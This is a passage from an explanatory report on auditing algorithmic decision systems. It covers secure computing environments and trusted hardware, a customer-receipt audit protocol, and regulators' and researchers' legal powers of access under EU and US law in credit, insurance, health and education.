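Zero-knowledge proofs suit an auditor who knows exactly what to calculate. An auditor who wants to explore the records can instead work in a secure environment, where people analyse data without taking them away:

1. The data holder puts the records on a computer from which the auditor cannot copy them.
2. The auditor writes the code, perhaps testing it first on artificial records.
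3. The auditor runs the code on the real records and follows up anything surprising.
4. Staff check the results before they leave, and hold back figures about groups so small that someone might recognise a person.

If the audited organisation's own staff do the checking, the organisation and the auditor should agree beforehand on what the staff may withhold. A secure environment protects the records but does not show that they are genuine, so the auditor still needs to compare a sample of them with the logs.

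Special hardware can authenticate part of the process. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer chip, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip hashes the model and the test program, runs the test, and signs the hashes with a key that only the chip holds. If the program includes the result in what the chip signs, an outsider can check which model produced it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that ran safety tests this way, so that outsiders did not have to trust the auditor's staff or computers. Outsiders still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip.

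Trusted hardware is more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for large language models, because the chip runs the model directly instead of proving every step. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits when people want evidence that depends only on cryptography, and trusted hardware when they are willing to rely on the chip.

### Connecting a proof to real decisions

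Suppose a lender commits to a model and 10,000 applications, and proves that the model's approval rates for two groups differ by 2 percentage points. The auditor can be confident that the committed model produces that gap on the committed applications, but still does not know whether those applications resemble the ones the lender receives, or whether the lender uses that model to decide them. A proof about the committed files alone cannot settle either question, because both depend on facts outside those files.

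OATH, the system from Franzese and colleagues, tries to close this gap with receipts from customers:

1. The lender commits to its model and proves that the gap is below an agreed limit on a dataset of its own.
2. Whenever a customer gets a decision, the customer's software sends the auditor a commitment to the application and the answer. This adds about 0.2 seconds.
3. Later, the lender proves that the gap is also below the limit across all the decisions it has recorded.
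4. The auditor picks a random sample of decisions from each group. For each one, the lender proves that the record matches the customer's receipt and that the committed model gave that answer.

If the sample has ν decisions from each group, and the reported gap differs from the true one by ε, then:

chance of detecting the difference ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 decisions from each group, the chance of missing a difference of 1 percentage point is at most about five in a billion, and the chance of missing a difference of 0.25 points is less than 1%. An audit of this size took about 83 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression models, including two trained on credit data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it would take 115 days for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters.

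The guarantee holds only if customers are real, give accurate information and use software that sends the receipts, and if the lender and the auditor do not collude. Each application must also state the customer's group, which many US lenders cannot ask about. OATH also adjusts the model by giving each group its own cut-off score. In US lending, separate cut-offs by race or sex would probably be disparate treatment, so a lender would have to use the receipts without that adjustment.

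Receipts also cannot show that the agreed calculation was the right one. The developer of the hospital care algorithm could have proved that its scores tracked costs, and the proof would not have revealed that cost was the wrong target.

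## Who can require access, and who cannot?

Proofs and secure environments help an auditor only if the company cooperates, and many auditors cannot force it to. Regulators can usually demand material by law. People affected by a decision have rights to information about their own cases. Contracted auditors see what their contract allows, and independent researchers have no general right to anything a private company holds.

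| Who | What they can demand | From whom | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authorities | Documentation, development data and, as a last resort, source code | Developers of high-risk systems | The developers' duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU equality bodies and similar | Documentation that exists under the AI Act | The market surveillance authority | The body must need it for its work |
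| US bank examiners | A bank's records, including its model files | The bank | A vendor may never have given the bank its code or data |
| People affected by a decision | An explanation in the EU, or the main reasons for a credit refusal in the US | The organisation responsible | Covers only their own case |
| Contracted auditors | Whatever the contract allows | The company that hired them | Usually a duty of confidentiality |
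| Independent researchers | Government records | Public bodies | Exemptions for trade secrets and privacy |

### What EU authorities can demand

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone systems, including those that grade students, select applicants for courses or assess whether someone is creditworthy. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

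Article 11 requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include:

- the system's purpose, general logic and main design choices
- what the system is designed to optimise
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the tests and metrics, including any for discriminatory effects, with signed and dated reports
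- how accurate the system is for the groups of people on whom it is meant to be used

The item on optimisation covers the target variable, so the developer of the US hospital care algorithm would have had to write down that it predicted cost.

This documentation goes to regulators, not the public. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's current online text, developers must give national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor.

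An authority can demand source code only if it gives its reasons and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must already have tried to assess this from the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Starting with data and documentation suits most questions, since an auditor can measure a disparity without reading code. An authority that suspects leakage would have a good argument for seeing the code early, because leakage is hard to spot from a written description.

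Article 74 mentions development data but not decision records, which an authority needs to find out how a system treats real applicants. The authority can use its general powers to demand other information from companies, but a lender may never have recorded its applicants' ethnicity.

Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to ask the company directly. If the documents do not establish whether a company has broken the law, a rights body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

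No outside auditor has to approve a credit or grading system before it goes on sale. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body. Providers of the other systems do their own assessments, so an authority may be the first outsider to read the documentation.

The supervisor can also depend on who built the underlying model. If Google sold a grading tool based on its own Gemini model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it, but if a small company built the tool on Gemini, a national authority would. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and provide access to its systems, and appoint independent experts. An outside auditor could examine a tool like Google's without the company's consent, but only if the AI Office appointed one.

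### Later deadlines and wider permission for bias checks

Authorities will have few of these documents to read for some time. The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in education and credit, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for medical devices and other Annex I products to August 2, 2028. It left the authorities' powers under Article 74 in place but postponed both the classification of high-risk systems and the duty to document them.

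EU lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. This is fair, because a company can hardly show that it meets an unfinished standard. But the lawmakers could have introduced the documentation duty earlier than the rest, since a developer doesn't need a technical standard to write down what a model predicts.

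A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. The amendment does not make clear whether a lender that retrains the same model on newer loans has changed its design. But high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The amendment also gives organisations more freedom to look for bias. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a, in force since July 27, extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. A bank that bought its credit model can now rely on the same provision as the model's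 developer. According to the law firm Cooley, lawmakers restored the condition that the use must be strictly necessary, after the Commission had proposed a looser test.

Several of the conditions matter to auditors:

- **Other data must be inadequate.** The organisation has to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not do. The experiments in which synthetic records hid racial gaps would help it make that case.
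- **Nobody else may have access.** The organisation cannot pass the sensitive data to other parties, so an independent researcher cannot obtain them this way. A hired auditor might be able to work inside the organisation's own systems, but the wording leaves room for argument.
- **The data must go.** The organisation has to delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. A later auditor could then not repeat the check, although the organisation could keep the group totals.

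Article 4a permits these checks but does not require the newly included organisations to carry them out, so a bank can still choose not to.

### An explanation for a refused customer

People affected by an automated decision have a separate right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer this information. The court that had to enforce the ruling then asked the EU's highest court what the firm should provide.

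According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The firm might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer with a score of 480 that the cut-off was 500, and that one fewer missed payment would have raised the score to 510.

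The court also limited what companies can withhold as a trade secret. A company that objects to disclosure must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria's data protection act had such a provision, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. In the Houston teachers' case, by contrast, the judge saw no need to make the software company reveal anything.

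This right helps a person challenge a decision, but it provides little evidence about groups. Customers could pool their explanations, much as the OpenSCHUFA volunteers pooled their credit reports. However, most requests will come from people whom a company has refused, and nobody can calculate an approval rate from refusals alone. The right also covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a hospital score that a doctor considers alongside other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, which could fill some of that gap.

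In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons, but the applicant has no right to learn how the model works or how the lender treated other applicants.

### US banks and insurers

US bank examiners can inspect a bank's records, but the records they find depend partly on what regulators have told banks to prepare. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still describes good practice, such as testing a model before use, comparing its predictions with what happened, and having independent experts challenge it. But it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or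 an unsafe practice.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and ordinary machine learning, but not generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model to assess mortgage applications, as researchers did in the paired tests, would therefore have to rely on its own policies. In April the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

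The definition of model risk matters more for discrimination than these exclusions do. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and they do not discuss discrimination. A model that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one small group might cost the bank very little and so count as low risk. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

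The agencies acknowledge that a vendor might not give a bank the code, data or methodology behind a model, but they still expect the bank to learn how the model works and monitor its results. If the vendor withholds the code, an examiner reviewing the bank's files will not find it either, although federal agencies can examine some companies that provide services to banks.

Insurance regulators are moving towards asking more detailed questions about AI. US states regulate insurance, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has developed a tool for examining insurers' use of AI. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes the tool's four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it manages the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them.

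Twelve states, including California and Florida, took part in a pilot of the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool that was due to run from March to September 2026. Depending on the state, an insurer may have had no choice about joining, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. The states rely on their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential, so policyholders and researchers are unlikely to see them. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* reports that regulators do not have to use the tool. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reports that industry groups still criticised it heavily.

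Draft minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) show that regulators planned two rounds of public comment this fall and hoped to adopt a final version of the tool at their Fall National Meeting. Insurers use the tool to describe their own systems, so, as with a model card, a regulator would have to check the answers against decision records.

### What US credit law still prohibits

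A regulator may have the legal power to require access but no reason to use it. Since July 21, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender still breaks the rules if it designs or applies a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy, intending to disadvantage a protected group. Cooley adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

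Under the old rule, an investigator could start from unequal approval rates. The new rule requires proof of intention, so the investigator needs evidence of why the lender chose a criterion, such as emails, design notes and earlier versions of the model. Approval rates can still help the investigator decide where to look, but a lender can have very unequal rates without intending them.

Opponents of the rule have brought two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first on May 27 and argues that the Bureau misread the statute. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test for discrimination and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer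 Finance Monitor. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the Bureau because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The second suit, which Rouzer describes, is before a federal court in Massachusetts, so the two courts could disagree.

Other laws still give some regulators and borrowers a reason to seek the data. The Fair Housing Act may support disparate-impact claims about mortgages, though it does not cover credit cards or most student loans. State law can cover more types of lending, as Massachusetts showed in its case against the student lender Earnest.

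New Jersey adopted a particularly broad rule in December 2025. It covers home lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026, and no judge had ruled when Romero (2026) reported the suit in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. According to the Association, the rule makes two changes that would help people who cannot examine a lender's internal workings.

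The Association complains that New Jersey's approach would require a lender to prove that no less discriminatory method could have met its goal, whereas it believes federal law puts the burden of proof on the challenger. New Jersey's approach has a practical advantage, because the lender already has the material needed to search for an alternative model. A borrower who had to produce that alternative would first need a court order to get the material from the lender.

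The other lets challengers rely on census or other population figures instead of the lender's own applicants. Suppose a lender requires a minimum income that 40% of adults in group B and 60% of those in group A earn. The ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold. Among people who actually apply, 85% of group B and 88% of group A might meet the requirement, a ratio of 0.97. The Association can reasonably object that the first figure describes people who never wanted a loan. But if the lender advertises its minimum, people who fall short will not apply and the second figure will miss them, so an auditor should calculate both.

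The Association also argues that the rule would push lenders into making decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. That would be a serious problem if lenders set different cut-offs by race, but it is a weaker objection to searching, as Upstart's monitor did, for a less harmful model that applies the same formula to every applicant.

### Health and student records

Privacy law can prevent an organisation from sharing records even when it wants to help. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, a hospital can give patient records to a researcher in four main ways:

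- with each patient's permission
- without permission, if a review board finds that the privacy risk is minimal and that the study would otherwise be impracticable
- as a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but can keep dates, under a written agreement
- as de-identified records, usually by removing 18 kinds of detail, including every date more precise than a year

The choice affects what an auditor can find. The studies of Epic's sepsis model, for example, depended on exact times. Records that contain only years would not show whether an alert came before or after an antibiotic, but a limited data set would. HIPAA does not require a hospital to offer researchers either kind of data.

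FERPA is the equivalent law for student records and applies to schools that receive federal education funds. A school generally needs consent from a parent, or from a student who is 18 or older, before it releases identifiable records. It can share them without consent for certain studies on its behalf, such as research to improve teaching, if the researcher signs an agreement. Officials can also let their representatives use records to evaluate publicly funded programmes. These exceptions do not cover a researcher whom the school has not invited.

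Schools can publish totals, but they often withhold figures for small groups. If each of 30 schools has 15 English learners, and the district withholds figures for groups of fewer than 20, school-by-school tables will omit all 450 students. The district could solve this by also publishing a combined total, which would not identify any student.

### How independent researchers get material

Independent researchers who have no right of access mostly depend on consent, public records or litigation. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. The EU's AI Act gives them no similar right to data on a bank's credit model or a school's grading software. It does provide for a public database that briefly describes each high-risk system's purpose, inputs and logic, which could at least help researchers decide what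 to ask for.

Some of the most detailed studies, including those of the hospital care algorithm and Wisconsin's dropout warnings, relied on organisations agreeing to give access. But an organisation that expects an embarrassing result can refuse. Published audits may therefore make AI systems in general look better than they are, since auditors are less likely to have examined the worst ones.

Public records laws apply to government bodies and usually do not cover a private company's own files. They also exempt trade secrets and private personal information, and an agency may release nothing until someone sues, as EFF did over Medicare's AI pilot. The public mortgage records are unusual because they come from private lenders.

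Litigation can force a company to hand over almost anything relevant through discovery, but someone must first have a legal claim, and a judge usually orders the experts who see the code to keep it confidential. The credit rule could therefore reduce access as well as liability. If the courts accept that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, borrowers will lose a claim that could have led to discovery of a lender's data. The lawsuits over the rule are unlikely to produce such data, because the judges will mainly review the Bureau's record of how it made the rule.

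### Why companies want secrecy

A company that has spent years building a model has good reason to keep it from competitors, but this is a stronger argument against publishing the model than against showing it to a regulator. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential, and an auditor can work on the company's own computers. Some of the most useful facts would also be of little help to a competitor, such as the fact that a hospital score predicts cost, or the number of women a lender refused.

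SCHUFA and others argue that people who know a formula will manipulate it. Whether that is a problem depends on the formula's inputs. A borrower who learns that late payments lower a score may start paying on time, which is what lenders want. A student who learned that DUO gave more points to people registered near their parents could register at a distant friend's address. The Dutch agency therefore had a reason not to publish its rule while it was in use, but that reason would not have justified hiding the rule from the data protection authority.

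Companies also cite the privacy of the people in their data, as Google did when it declined to release its breast cancer model. Group totals with noise added can address that concern when an auditor only needs to measure a disparity, but not when the auditor needs individual records to explain it.

Companies also have reason to avoid audits because the results may become evidence against them. US credit law protects the results of some voluntary tests, such as sending paired testers to a branch, if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. But it does not protect statistics from a lender's ordinary loan files, so a cautious lawyer might advise a lender not to calculate approval rates by race.
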